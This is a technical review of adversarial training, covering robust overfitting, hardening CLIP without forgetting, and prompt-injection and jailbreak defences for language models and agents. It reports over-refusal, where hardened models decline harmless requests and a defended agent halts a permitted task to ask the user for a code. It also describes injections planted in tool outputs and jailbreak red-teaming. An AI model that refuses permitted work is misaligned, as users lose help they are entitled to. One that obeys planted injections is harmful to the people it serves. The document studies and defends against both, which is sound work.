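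In distillation, a student network learns to match the probabilities predicted by a teacher network. The choice of teacher can prevent robust overfitting or bring it back. Lee and Chung compared the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of two robust teachers' predictions on the pictures that students can't learn. One teacher had an average entropy of 0.06, about the same as a prediction of 99% for one class and 1% for another. The other had an entropy of 1.88, not far below the maximum of 2.30 for ten classes.

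| Teacher on the hard pictures | Final clean accuracy | Final AutoAttack accuracy | Decline from peak robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 84.3% | 40.7% | 7.2 points |
| Uncertain | 85.1% | 50.6% | 0.5 points |

The figures are averages over five distillation methods. Across a wider set of published models, more robust teachers tended to produce less robust students. To choose a teacher, Lee and Chung recommend training one ordinary PGD network to its peak, collecting the training pictures it gets wrong, and preferring a teacher that is uncertain about those pictures under attack.

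Weight perturbation changes the weights during training instead of the labels. In Yu and colleagues' version, each update first shifts the weights in the direction that most increases the loss on small-loss pictures, then computes the gradient at the shifted weights. A network can do well in this training only if small changes to its weights don't undo what it has learned. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 0.4 points, compared with 5.9 for plain training in the same study. The main comparison covers only robust accuracy, so a team trying the method would need to measure clean accuracy itself.

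Yu and colleagues also tried giving small-loss pictures more weight in the loss. Accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 52.3% to 56.9% and barely declined afterwards. But accuracy under AutoAttack was only 28.1%, far lower than with plain training, so a flat PGD curve doesn't prove that a remedy works.

### More data and today's generated data sets

Rice and colleagues got their largest gain from extra pictures. When they added 500,000 pictures labelled by an ordinary classifier, the best checkpoint reached 59.8% accuracy under PGD-10 and 82.8% on clean pictures. Early stopping on the original data gave 53.1% and 81.8%.

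The long decline largely disappeared, but the choice of checkpoint still mattered because robust accuracy varied by almost 10 points between epochs, even after training accuracy had levelled off. Over the last five epochs, robust accuracy averaged only 52.9% and clean accuracy 77.0%.

Generated data sets can now be a thousand times larger. Bartoldson's best network was trained on one with 500 million pictures. An ordinary 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10 shows the network each of the 50,000 training pictures 200 times, or 10 million pictures in total. A run of the same length would cover only a fiftieth of the generated set. With so little repetition, a network has less chance to memorize the pictures, so robust overfitting should be much weaker.

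That expectation is based on the proposed mechanism and an experiment with far fewer pictures. It is not based on comparing the best and last checkpoints from runs of this size, so it is still unclear whether the problem disappears. Longer runs repeat pictures more often, and a training mixture may repeat its few real pictures far more often than its generated ones. The curve on held-out pictures is therefore still worth recording.

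### A stopping procedure

1. Before training, set aside at least 1,000 real, labelled pictures, and more if there are many classes. Keep them out of the data for any image generator or labelling network as well, since their content could otherwise leak into the training set.
2. Start with a high learning rate and plan one sudden drop. Save the weights after every epoch, including the averaged weights if the method uses them.
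3. After each epoch, measure clean and PGD-10 accuracy on the held-out pictures, and PGD-10 accuracy on a fixed sample of training pictures. A decline on the held-out pictures alone is robust overfitting, while a collapse on both is probably catastrophic overfitting, which calls for a better attack.
4. Continue until after the first learning-rate drop, because the best checkpoint often comes just after it. Then stop when robust accuracy on the held-out pictures has stayed below its best value for about 20 epochs. With a schedule that lowers the rate gradually, finish the run and try a shorter one if the best checkpoint came early.
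5. List the checkpoints within about a point of the best robust accuracy. The held-out set can't separate them reliably, so prefer the one with the highest clean accuracy.
6. Run AutoAttack on that checkpoint, still with the held-out pictures. For plain PGD training on CIFAR-10, the result is usually about 5 points below PGD-10. A much larger gap suggests gradient masking, and then AutoAttack should decide between the candidates.
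7. Use the test set once, on the chosen checkpoint.

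## Hardening a pretrained model without erasing its skills

Most of the networks discussed so far learned a single task. A large pretrained model can do many things, and it is usually too expensive to train adversarially from the start. Developers instead fine-tune it, which means continuing its training briefly on a smaller data set. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) made an image-text model robust with about 0.2% of the computation of its original training. But the data for such a short run cover only a few of the model's skills, and the model can lose the others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

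### How narrow training overwrites a skill

Fine-tuning changes weights that many skills share. Suppose a model has two weights, both equal to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of two inputs. One of its skills is to output 2 for the input (1, 1). To resist an attack, it should also output 0 for the input (1, 0), but it outputs 1. Training on the attacked input alone lowers the first weight to 0. The second weight stays at 1, because the second input is 0 and so that weight doesn't affect the output. The model now handles the attack but outputs 1 instead of 2 for (1, 1).

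The weights (0, 2) would have given both correct outputs. Nothing in the training data favoured them over (0, 1).

Forgetting differs from the accuracy loss that occurs when a model is adversarially trained from scratch. That loss affects the task the model is training on, and its possible causes include fragile features and a shortage of examples. Forgetting affects tasks outside the training data and can happen even when one set of weights could perform all the tasks well. It is measured against the same model before fine-tuning. Both losses can occur in one run, since the fragile features removed by training may also have supported the model's other skills.

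### CLIP after training on one data set

The clearest measurements were made on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of pictures and texts. Its image encoder and text encoder give similar embeddings to a picture and a text that fits it. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its embedding with those of texts such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

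The standard method for hardening CLIP, called TeCoA, attacks pictures from one labelled data set and trains the image encoder to match each attacked picture to the text for its class. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, applied it to Tiny ImageNet with an attack budget of 1/255. They tested the model on Tiny ImageNet and 15 other data sets, with subjects ranging from pets to satellite pictures. Average clean accuracy across the 16 fell from 59.98% to 46.99%.

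Fine-tuning on unaltered Tiny ImageNet pictures also lowered the average, to 54.76%. Narrow training alone explains about 5 of the 13 points, and the other 8 appear only when the model trains on attacked pictures. Those 8 points may reflect both further forgetting and the accuracy loss that usually comes with robustness. Adversarial fine-tuning moved the weights further from their original values than ordinary fine-tuning did, which is consistent with further forgetting.

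A developer who tests only on the training data set can miss lost accuracy on other data sets. Schlarmann and colleagues ran TeCoA on ImageNet with a larger CLIP model and a budget of 2/255. Clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from 74.9% to 80.2%, while the average over 13 other data sets fell from 73.1% to 60.0%. On a data set of car models, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 50.1%. TeCoA's training loss compares pictures only with the texts for ImageNet's classes, so it can distort the embeddings that distinguish other classes.

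### Guidance from the frozen original

Wang and colleagues' own method, PMG-AFT, uses a frozen copy of the original CLIP as a guide:

1. Attack a training picture $x$ so that the current model gets it wrong. Call the result $x'$.
2. Give $x'$ to both models and compute their class probabilities, $p_\theta(x')$ for the current model and $p_0(x')$ for the frozen one.
3. Update the current model's image encoder to lower the loss

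$$L(p_\theta(x'),y)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x')\,\|\,p_0(x')\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x')\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. The first term is the TeCoA loss. The second keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model. The third, much like the second term of TRADES, penalizes differences between the model's predictions for the attacked and the clean picture.

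Adding only the second term to TeCoA raised average clean accuracy from 46.99% to 58.28% and robust accuracy from 26.96% to 28.44%. Adding the third term as well raised robust accuracy to about 32% but lowered clean accuracy to about 56%.

The frozen model is a flawed guide because it isn't robust. If the attack on the current model also causes an error in the frozen one, the second term pulls the prediction towards a wrong answer.

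### Matching the original embeddings

FARE, the method of Schlarmann and colleagues, avoids that problem by showing the frozen model only clean pictures. It works on the embeddings directly and needs neither labels nor texts:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi_\theta(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

The frozen encoder computes the embedding $\phi_0(x)$ of the clean picture. The attack then looks for the change δ that moves the current model's embedding furthest from $\phi_0(x)$, and the weight update reduces that distance. Because δ = 0 is an allowed change, a small loss also means that the current model's embedding of the clean picture is still close to $\phi_0(x)$.

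This protects zero-shot classification for every possible class name. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if a picture's embedding moves by a distance $D$, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most $2D/\|\phi_0(x)\|$. If the original embedding has length 10 and moves by 0.5, no similarity changes by more than 0.1. The guarantee applies to pictures whose embeddings stay close to the original, and training controls that distance only for pictures like those in its data set.

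With a training budget of 2/255, FARE averaged 67.0% clean accuracy on the 13 other data sets, recovering 7 of the 13 points that TeCoA lost. Robust accuracy at 2/255 was about the same, at 43.1% for FARE and 43.6% for TeCoA. Against attacks at 4/255, FARE was weaker, with 20.5% compared with TeCoA's 27.0%. FARE also failed to preserve accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures, where the original model scored 62.6%, TeCoA 26.1% and FARE 25.4%. A plausible reason is that ImageNet has few satellite pictures.

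Preserving the embeddings also helps other models that use them. LLaVA, a language model that receives pictures through CLIP's image encoder, averaged 76.2 on four captioning and question-answering tasks with the original encoder. Without retraining LLaVA, the average was 71.1 with the FARE encoder and 61.6 with the TeCoA encoder.

### Later comparisons disagree about the guide

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) and *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later retrained these methods on Tiny ImageNet with a budget of 1/255. Each cell gives average clean accuracy followed by average robust accuracy under PGD. Only the 2024 averages include Tiny ImageNet.

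| Model | Wang and colleagues | Xing and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 60.0% / 17.4% | 61.5% / 2.7% | – |
| Fine-tuned on clean pictures | 54.8% / 13.8% | 55.8% / 2.9% | 52.7% / 6.6% |
| TeCoA | 47.0% / 27.0% | 40.3% / 26.5% | 43.1% / 26.0% |
| PMG-AFT | 55.7% / 32.0% | 42.3% / 28.8% | 37.4% / 27.5% |
| FARE | – | 51.0% / 20.0% | 58.7% / 17.9% |

PMG-AFT's clean accuracy was almost 9 points higher than TeCoA's in the paper that introduced it, 2 points higher in the first repeat, and almost 6 points lower in the second. PMG-AFT kept its small advantage in robustness. Xing and colleagues found that how pictures are resized and prepared strongly affects the results on three of the data sets, which may explain part of the disagreement.

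Wang's accuracy figures under PGD also look too high. The original CLIP kept 17.4% accuracy under the PGD attack but only 1.7% under AutoAttack, and PMG-AFT's accuracy fell from 32.0% to 17.9%.

FARE had the highest clean accuracy of the three hardened models in both repeats, but the lowest robust accuracy. Compared with TeCoA, its clean accuracy was 11 points higher and its robust accuracy 7 points lower in one repeat, and 16 points higher and 8 points lower in the other. FARE is therefore the safer choice when the model's other skills matter most. TeCoA or PMG-AFT makes sense only if robustness is worth a large loss of clean accuracy.

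Zhang and colleagues achieved higher clean and robust accuracy than TeCoA and PMG-AFT by attacking each picture's match to several descriptions of its class instead of one fixed phrase. Their model averaged 55.3% clean accuracy and 35.4% robust accuracy, with robust accuracy of 30.1% under AutoAttack. Much of this comes from an earlier training loss that the method builds on, which by itself reached 54.6% clean and 31.5% robust accuracy.

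More generally, Xing and colleagues advise developers to use adversarial fine-tuning "sparingly" on large pretrained models and not to rely on it as the only defence. Their alternative leaves the model's weights unchanged and alters each suspicious image at test time, moving its embedding away from where the attacker put it. This method reached 59.8% accuracy on clean images and 39.2% on attacked ones. However, the attacker in this test knew the model's weights but not the defence, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that an attack designed around the defence could defeat it. The clean accuracy lost in all three comparisons is a better reason to take their advice seriously than this result.

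### Why freezing most weights is not enough

Training fewer parameters may not protect a model's other skills. In adversarial prompt tuning, both CLIP encoders stay frozen, and training adjusts only a few vectors that replace the words "a photo of a". In *Learning What Not to Learn*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) split the classes of 11 data sets into two groups and tuned the prompt on one group, with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

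| Method | Trained classes, clean / robust | New classes, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, no prompt tuning | 44.5% / 14.6% | 42.2% / 16.1% |
| Standard adversarial prompt tuning | 58.6% / 27.4% | 30.1% / 11.0% |
| ADAPT | 60.0% / 27.5% | 39.0% / 15.7% |

The TeCoA row shows that the two groups are about equally hard, so the gap in the second row comes from the tuning. On one data set, the loss under attack kept rising for new classes but stayed flat for trained ones. A team that chose its checkpoint by robust accuracy on held-out images of the trained classes would miss this rise.

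ADAPT, Chen and colleagues' method, trains extra "decoy" prompts to learn shortcuts that work only for the trained classes, and pushes the real prompt in a different direction. It also penalizes distance from the text embeddings of the original phrase. Removing that penalty hurt performance more than removing any other part, lowering clean accuracy on new classes to 34.1% and robust accuracy to 12.5%. Even the full method performed slightly worse on new classes than no prompt tuning.

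Sparse fine-tuning changes only a small share of the model's weights. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) describes a method that spends one epoch finding the weights with the largest gradients under attack, then trains only the top 5%. A vision transformer trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached 82.6% clean accuracy and 41.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 85.0% and 41.2% when all weights were trained. The method saves memory, but the experiments don't show whether it preserves the model's other skills, because they don't include unrelated tasks.

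Sparse fine-tuning may not preserve a pretrained model's skills, because the weights it changes are also among the most important for ordinary performance. In a fully fine-tuned network, setting the 5% of weights with the largest gradients to zero lowered clean accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%. Zeroing a random 5% lowered it only to 81.8%.

### A penalty on ordinary data

For a language model, developers can add a set of ordinary prompts, often called a retain set, and penalize changes in the model's output on them:

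$$L_{\text{attack}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(u,a)}\Big[\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid u,a_{<i})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid u,a_{<i})\big)\Big]$$

Here $u$ is an ordinary request, $a$ is an answer to it, and $a_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before token $i$. At every token, the penalty compares the probabilities that the original model $p_0$ and the current model $p_\theta$ assign to all possible next tokens. The utility loss of continuous adversarial training only raises the probability of one given answer, so it can pull the model towards the writing style of its author.

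The weight λ sets how much robustness the developer will give up to keep ordinary behaviour unchanged. Its value matters more when the two goals conflict. In the example with two weights, adding a squared-error penalty for the lost skill leads to (0, 2) for any positive λ, if training runs long enough. Now suppose an ordinary request also looks like (1, 0) and needs the output 1, while the correct output for the attack is still 0. With squared errors, the first weight settles at λ/(1+λ), which is 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.9 for λ = 9. Raising λ then protects the ordinary request but makes the model less robust.

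Increasing λ does not help preserve a skill that is missing from the retain set, so a team should check whether the set includes the lost skill before increasing it.

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) combines the two terms into one for agents that face prompt injection. A frozen copy of the model generates tasks that require tools, solves them, and separately writes injections to plant in the tools' outputs. The model in training receives each conversation with or without the injections, and either way it learns to match the frozen copy's next-token probabilities for the clean version. The clean conversations act as the retain set, so there is no separate λ. The closest equivalent is the proportion of clean to injected conversations.

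### Evidence for and against a loss

The best-known argument that adversarial training need not make large language models less capable comes from Google DeepMind's work on Gemini 2.5. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model on successful injections paired with safe responses. They generated those responses with a version of the model that had a warning in its prompt, so the responses stayed close to the model's normal output. They acknowledge that earlier studies found small but noticeable losses from adversarial fine-tuning, but they report no noticeable loss for Gemini.

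Their published evidence for this is weak. They report only a score of 1392 on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. That score was level with other top models at the time, but they give no score for a Gemini 2.5 trained without the attack data. The model could have lost some ability to adversarial training and still scored well because of its other improvements.

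The gain in robustness was also limited. A fresh attack in which a language model kept refining the injection succeeded against the hardened model 53.6% of the time in an email scenario and 94.6% in a calendar scenario, compared with 99.8% and 100% against Gemini 2.0. Because the defence was only partial, its small effect on the model's skills doesn't show that a stronger defence would do as little harm.

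The RAISED experiments include the same models before training and SecAlign++, an earlier method that trains a model to prefer answers to the user's request over answers that follow an injection. The table gives some results for Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google. Higher is better in every row except the last.

| Test | Original | SecAlign++ | RAISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 75.1% | 73.0% | 75.2% |
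| HumanEval (programming) | 95.1% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| WorkBench (office tasks with tools) | 55.9% | 66.0% | 61.5% |
| AgentDojo tasks without attacks | 84.5% | 77.3% | 83.5% |
| AgentDyn tasks without attacks | 61.7% | 45.6% | 60.0% |
| Successful attacks in AgentDojo | 39.5% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

Across ten capability benchmarks, RAISED kept both Gemma and a second model, Nemotron, close to their original scores, with no consistent decline. Some scores fell slightly. Nemotron dropped from 60.1% to 59.3% on MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge test, and from 46.2% to 42.7% on ToolTalk, a test of tool use in conversation.

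These results show that a model can become far more resistant to a fixed set of injections with little loss of ability. They don't cover attackers who adapt to the finished model, because Dhouib and colleagues used only attacks written without access to it.

### Whether the benchmarks could detect a loss

A set of benchmarks can miss a serious problem with a defended model. On Gemma, SecAlign++ did better than the original model on four of five tool-use benchmarks without attacks, but its task completion rate on AgentDyn was 16 points lower. AgentDyn tasks can require an agent to follow legitimate instructions that arrive through a tool, and models trained to resist injections sometimes refuse to act on these. Benchmarks whose tools return only facts don't test for such refusals. In one of Dhouib's examples, the original model changes a password by fetching a verification code with its tools,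 while the defended model stops and asks the user for the code, even though it was told to finish the task alone.

Something similar happened with pictures. With the TeCoA encoder, LLaVA's score on a test of science questions fell from 64.5 to 61.1. Its captioning score on COCO, a set of images of everyday scenes, fell from 115.5 to 98.4, a percentage drop almost three times as large.

Small losses are also hard to detect on small benchmarks. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and a model that already solves 95% of them is near the ceiling. GPQA-Diamond, another of the ten benchmarks, has 198 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.6 points. A loss of 2 points could easily go unnoticed on either. Leaderboards based on human votes are also insensitive to small differences. On LMArena's scale, a model rated 10 points below another should still win about 48.6% of their direct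 comparisons.

Dhouib and colleagues used a more sensitive measure, comparing the original and trained models' next-token probabilities throughout the original model's answers to 500 ordinary questions. With self-distillation, the RAISED objective, the two models had the same most likely token 99.3% of the time. On the same training data, fine-tuning on fixed answers caused 44 times as much divergence as self-distillation, and preference training of the kind SecAlign++ uses caused 29 times as much. As Dhouib and colleagues point out, divergence isn't the same as lost ability, but it shows where to check for losses.

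The "safety tax", a term that often comes up in this debate, is the reasoning ability a model loses when developers fine-tune it to behave safely, for example to refuse harmful requests. **The safety tax comes from safety fine-tuning, not from adversarial training**, because safety fine-tuning doesn't require an attack that searches for the current model's failures. The comparison is still useful because narrow data can overwrite skills with or without an attack. For instance, if the training answers are short refusals, a reasoning model practises answering without reasoning. But developers can't use the size of the safety tax to predict how much ability a model will lose in adversarial training.

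### Forgetting earlier attacks

A model can also forget robustness. Developers discover new attacks after a model is finished, and the response that takes the least computation is to fine-tune the model on each new attack, a process called continual robust training.

In the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier needs different features to resist the ℓ∞ attack than to resist the ℓ2 attack. When an ℓ∞-robust classifier is fine-tuned on the ℓ2 attack alone, it switches features and loses almost all its ℓ∞ robustness. The training loss doesn't reflect this drop because the second round includes no ℓ∞ attack.

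The usual remedy is to keep earlier attacks in the training mixture. This can't fully work when the attacks conflict, as they do in this problem, but combined training worked well for Tamber and colleagues' rerankers. A model trained on all the attacks at once is a useful control. If it resists an old attack that the sequentially trained model no longer resists, the cause is forgetting, and replaying old attacks should help. If both models fail, the attacks may conflict, or the model may need more data or capacity.

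Testing for this requires running the old attack method again on the new model, not just replaying saved attacks. Injections written for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model and 18% against Gemini 2.5, yet the fresh attack in the calendar scenario still succeeded 94.6% of the time.

### Tests before and after

1. Before training, list the skills the model must keep and choose a test for each. Include tasks far from the fine-tuning data, since the largest losses may be there. Leave out tests on which the model already scores close to 100%.
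2. Save the original model's answers, and record its success rate against every known attack.
3. Train a control model on the same data without attacks, for the same number of steps. If it loses as much as the hardened model, the narrow data are the problem. If it loses much less, the attacks or the budget are responsible.
4. During training, measure the divergence from the original model on several hundred ordinary inputs that appear in neither the training data nor the retain set. When it jumps, run the skill tests before continuing.
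5. Afterwards, compare the two models task by task. If the new model fails 60 of 1,000 tasks that the original solved, and solves 40 that it failed, the net loss is 2 points. With no real change in ability, the net difference would typically be about 10 tasks, so a difference of 20 is worth investigating. Count refusals separately from wrong answers.
6. For an agent, include tasks without attacks that it can finish only by following legitimate instructions from a tool.
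7. Run every earlier attack again from the beginning against the new model. If one has become more successful, add it back to the training mixture and repeat the skill tests.

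## Checking for refusals of harmless requests

A language model trained to resist jailbreaks may also start refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Knowledge tests can miss this over-refusal almost completely, so a developer has to check for it separately.

### How refusals spread

Any feature that separates the harmful requests in the training data from the ordinary ones helps lower the training loss, even if it is unrelated to harm. For example, most of the harmful requests were commands, and Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that models tended to refuse commands but answer polite questions. The model trained with R2D2, the earlier method that searches over real tokens, even refused "Tell me a story".

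Attacks during training can make a model refuse more harmless requests. Suppose a model gives each request a danger score and refuses anything above a threshold. Harmful requests score 10, ordinary ones score 0, and "Tell me how to kill a Linux process" scores 4 because of the word "kill". Without an attack, a threshold of 5 handles all three correctly. If an attacker can lower the score of a harmful request by 7 points, the threshold has to drop below 3 to catch it, and the model then refuses the question about Linux. The training loss stays low because the training data contain no question like that.

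### Why knowledge tests miss the problem

Hu and colleagues tested their hardened models' knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and their refusals of harmless requests with the 250 safe prompts of XSTest, many of which contain alarming words. Their comparison included latent adversarial training, which shifts the model's internal activations, and circuit breakers, which redirect the internal representations behind harmful answers towards a refusal.

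| Model | Training | MMLU | Safe prompts answered, of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Original model | 63.8% | 165 |
| | Continuous training | 63.7% | 116 |
| | Latent adversarial training | 61.9% | 111 |
| | Suffixes and shifts (MixAT) | 61.2% | 114 |
| | Diffusion prompts only | 64.4% | 134 |
| | Diffusion prompts and shifts | 63.9% | 116 |
| | Circuit breakers | 63.6% | 168 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original model | 78.9% | 187 |
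| | Continuous training | 78.7% | 136 |
| | Suffixes and shifts (MixAT) | 77.8% | 97 |
| | Diffusion prompts and shifts | 77.3% | 116 |

After continuous training, Llama's MMLU score was only 0.1 points lower, but the model answered 49 fewer of the 250 safe prompts, falling from 66.0% to 46.4%. Qwen lost 0.2 points on MMLU and answered 51 fewer prompts, falling from 74.8% to 54.4%. The original Llama already failed to answer 85 of the prompts, so a hardened model's score is hard to interpret without the original model's score.

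The training data for circuit breakers included XSTest, so the model's 168 answers show that it learned to answer those prompts, but they are weak evidence that the method avoids refusals of other harmless requests. The differences between the four Llama models with 111 to 116 answers are small enough to be due to chance.

On Qwen, adding diffusion prompts to continuous training made the model far more robust, but it answered 20 fewer safe prompts. On Llama, the models trained with each method both answered 116. This tie is partly due to different settings, because Hu and colleagues gave the penalty on ordinary data a weight of 0.45 in the diffusion run and 0.25 in the run with continuous training alone. The Llama model trained on diffusion prompts without shifted embeddings answered 18 more prompts than the one trained with both. This fits the idea that stronger training attacks lower the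 refusal threshold, although it is based on a single pair of runs.

MMLU misses these refusals partly because exam questions rarely look like harmful requests. Some tests, such as the science test ARC, also give the model no opportunity to refuse, because they only compare the probabilities it gives to a few listed answers.

Xhonneux and colleagues found a third reason in 2024. A chat model normally receives each message inside a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends. Researchers were using the template when they tested safety but not when they tested knowledge. Real users don't switch between the two formats, and a model can refuse many requests with the template while still looking useful without it.

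Without the template, the R2D2 model scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly above the 60.3% of Zephyr-7B, a similar model without adversarial training. With the template, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions and Zephyr refused none. The models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained with continuous training also refused some questions. Their version of Zephyr refused 217, and their versions of Mistral-7B and Phi-3-Mini refused 20 each.

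Even with the template restored, MMLU is still not a good test of over-refusal. The 308 refusals are 5.4% of the questions, and they lower the model's score by only about 3 points if it would have got the usual share of them right. The same model refused 23 of 40 harmless commands, such as requests to explain photosynthesis or the rules of soccer.

Xhonneux and colleagues checked the replies to those 40 commands by hand. Searching for words such as "Sorry" is faster and works well when every refusal in the training data begins that way. The search misses refusals that are worded differently and replies that change the subject, so someone should still read a sample of the replies it doesn't flag.

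### Tracing the trade-off curve

A single hardened model shows one combination of robustness and helpfulness. To see other combinations, a developer can train several models that differ only in the weight λ of the penalty on ordinary data, then plot the share of safe prompts each model answers against the share of harmful behaviours on which it resists attack. The developer can drop any model that another one beats on both measures. The rest form the trade-off curve, and the choice among them depends on how much harm a successful attack or a needless refusal would do.

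Hu and colleagues drew such a curve for Llama by varying λ and the number of attack steps. At every level of helpfulness, training on diffusion prompts and shifts made the model more robust than the earlier methods did. One version answered nearly as many safe prompts as the original model and was still about as robust as models trained with the earlier methods. Going from 1 to 16 diffusion prompts per harmful behaviour increased robustness, while the share of safe prompts the model answered stayed at around 40%.

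The choice of attack for the robustness axis can change how the models rank. Hu and colleagues used only diffusion prompts. By that measure, the Llama model trained on diffusion prompts alone beats the one also trained with shifts on both robustness and helpfulness. But random changes to the text still break the diffusion-only model on most behaviours. A safer measure is the share of behaviours that no attack in the test can break.

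The loss function can also limit how hard training pushes towards refusal. Xhonneux and colleagues tested a version of continuous training, called CAPO, that minimizes

$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Here $h$ is the logarithm of a ratio, the preference of the model under attack for the safe answer over the harmful one divided by the original model's preference without an attack. With β = 0.25 the target for $h$ is 2, so the preference should become e², or about 7.4, times as strong. The loss rises again if $h$ goes past the target.

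CAPO caused less over-refusal than the usual continuous training, even though it used no ordinary conversations. Phi-3-Mini answered 39 of the 40 harmless commands before training, 26 after the usual continuous training and 36 after CAPO. On MMLU with the template, the CAPO version refused 2 questions instead of 20. A very small β makes the target very large and removes this protection. In tests on Gemma, another small model, MMLU accuracy at the smallest β was about 25%, the same as guessing among four answers.

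### Training on harmless look-alikes

Raising λ does little to prevent refusals of the question about the Linux process if the ordinary data contain nothing similar, as with any skill missing from the retain set. Adding this harmless look-alike to the ordinary data penalizes the model for refusing it. If the model can use only the danger score, the threshold has to rise above 4, and the model no longer resists an attack that lowers scores by 7. But the penalty may also lead the model to learn a second feature, such as whether the thing to be killed is a program or a person. It can then answer the question and still refuse the disguised harmful requests.

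In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used look-alikes on a large scale at Anthropic. They trained separate filters to detect requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The training data start from a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless topics. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. A language model writes examples for every topic, which are then translated, paraphrased or disguised as jailbreaks. Since this is done to harmless examples too, an odd format or a foreign language is not enough to mark a request as harmful.

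Sharma and colleagues consider the harmless list essential for limiting over-refusal, and they also found that robustness dropped without it. A filter that flags school chemistry as weapons-related needs a higher threshold to keep false alarms rare, and the higher threshold lets more real attacks through.

One drawback of look-alikes is that attackers can imitate them. In Anthropic's tests with outside attackers, one of the two most successful strategies was to reword a harmful question until it seemed innocent. Look-alikes also make over-refusal harder to measure, as the circuit-breaker result shows. A developer who trains on one type, such as violent words with an innocent meaning, should also test on others, like questions about fictional crimes or the history of a weapon.

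### Using a separate filter

A filter doesn't change the main model's weights, so it can't erase the model's skills or make the model itself more likely to refuse. Developers can change the filter's threshold without retraining, and they can limit its scope to a few dangerous subjects. Unlike adversarial training, though, a filter adds computation to every conversation. Anthropic's researchers turned to filters after finding in early experiments that fine-tuning the model on successful attacks didn't generalize reliably, for example from ordinary text to code.

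Their system has one filter that checks the user's input and another that checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. Filters can over-refuse badly too. In more than 3,000 hours of attacks on the first version, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all harmful questions in a field. But that version would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

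For the improved version, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the harmless list, reset the thresholds and added more kinds of altered examples. With a constitution for chemical weapons, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and increased computation by 23.7%. They blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unfiltered model. With the broader constitution from the first version, the improved system refused about 1.74% of traffic. Because the researchers made several changes at once, we can't attribute the drop from 44% to the harmless list alone.

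In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced both drawbacks further. They replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. They then put a filter that needs less compute in front of it, so that only suspicious exchanges reach the exchange classifier. In the final system, this first filter is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the main model computes anyway, and it passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

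| System | Added computation, relative to the previous generation | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues highlight the drop in the refusal rate from the 0.38% published in 2025 to 0.05%. Their own measurement of the previous generation, 0.073%, is a fairer starting point because that system covers the same weapons as the new ones. By that measure, the final system refuses about a third less traffic than the previous generation, but slightly more than the two systems in between. The saving in computation is much larger. If the previous generation added roughly a quarter to the computation needed to run the model, the new one adds less than 1%.

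### Comparing refusal rates

Llama refuses more than half of the safe XSTest prompts after continuous training, while Anthropic's latest filters refuse one request in 2,000. These figures don't show that filters are a thousand times better, because they come from very different mixtures of requests. The overall refusal rate is

$$\text{refusal rate}=\sum_k (\text{share of requests of type } k)\times(\text{refusal rate for type } k)$$

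Suppose one harmless request in 1,000 has alarming wording, and a model refuses 50% of those and 0.01% of the others. It would refuse about 0.06% of harmless requests in real traffic, but 50% in a test made up entirely of harmless requests with alarming wording.

Sharma and colleagues allowed for this difference when they chose thresholds for Anthropic's filters. They let the filters raise refusals by up to 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats, and by up to 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. Refusal rates can also differ between two samples of real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and the same systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of Anthropic's traffic.

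The published rates also measure different things. The 0.38 points are an increase over the refusal rate of a model that already refused some conversations. The 0.05% is the share of requests that the filters flagged during a month-long trial on live traffic, and some of those requests were presumably harmful. An XSTest score counts every failure to answer, whatever the cause.

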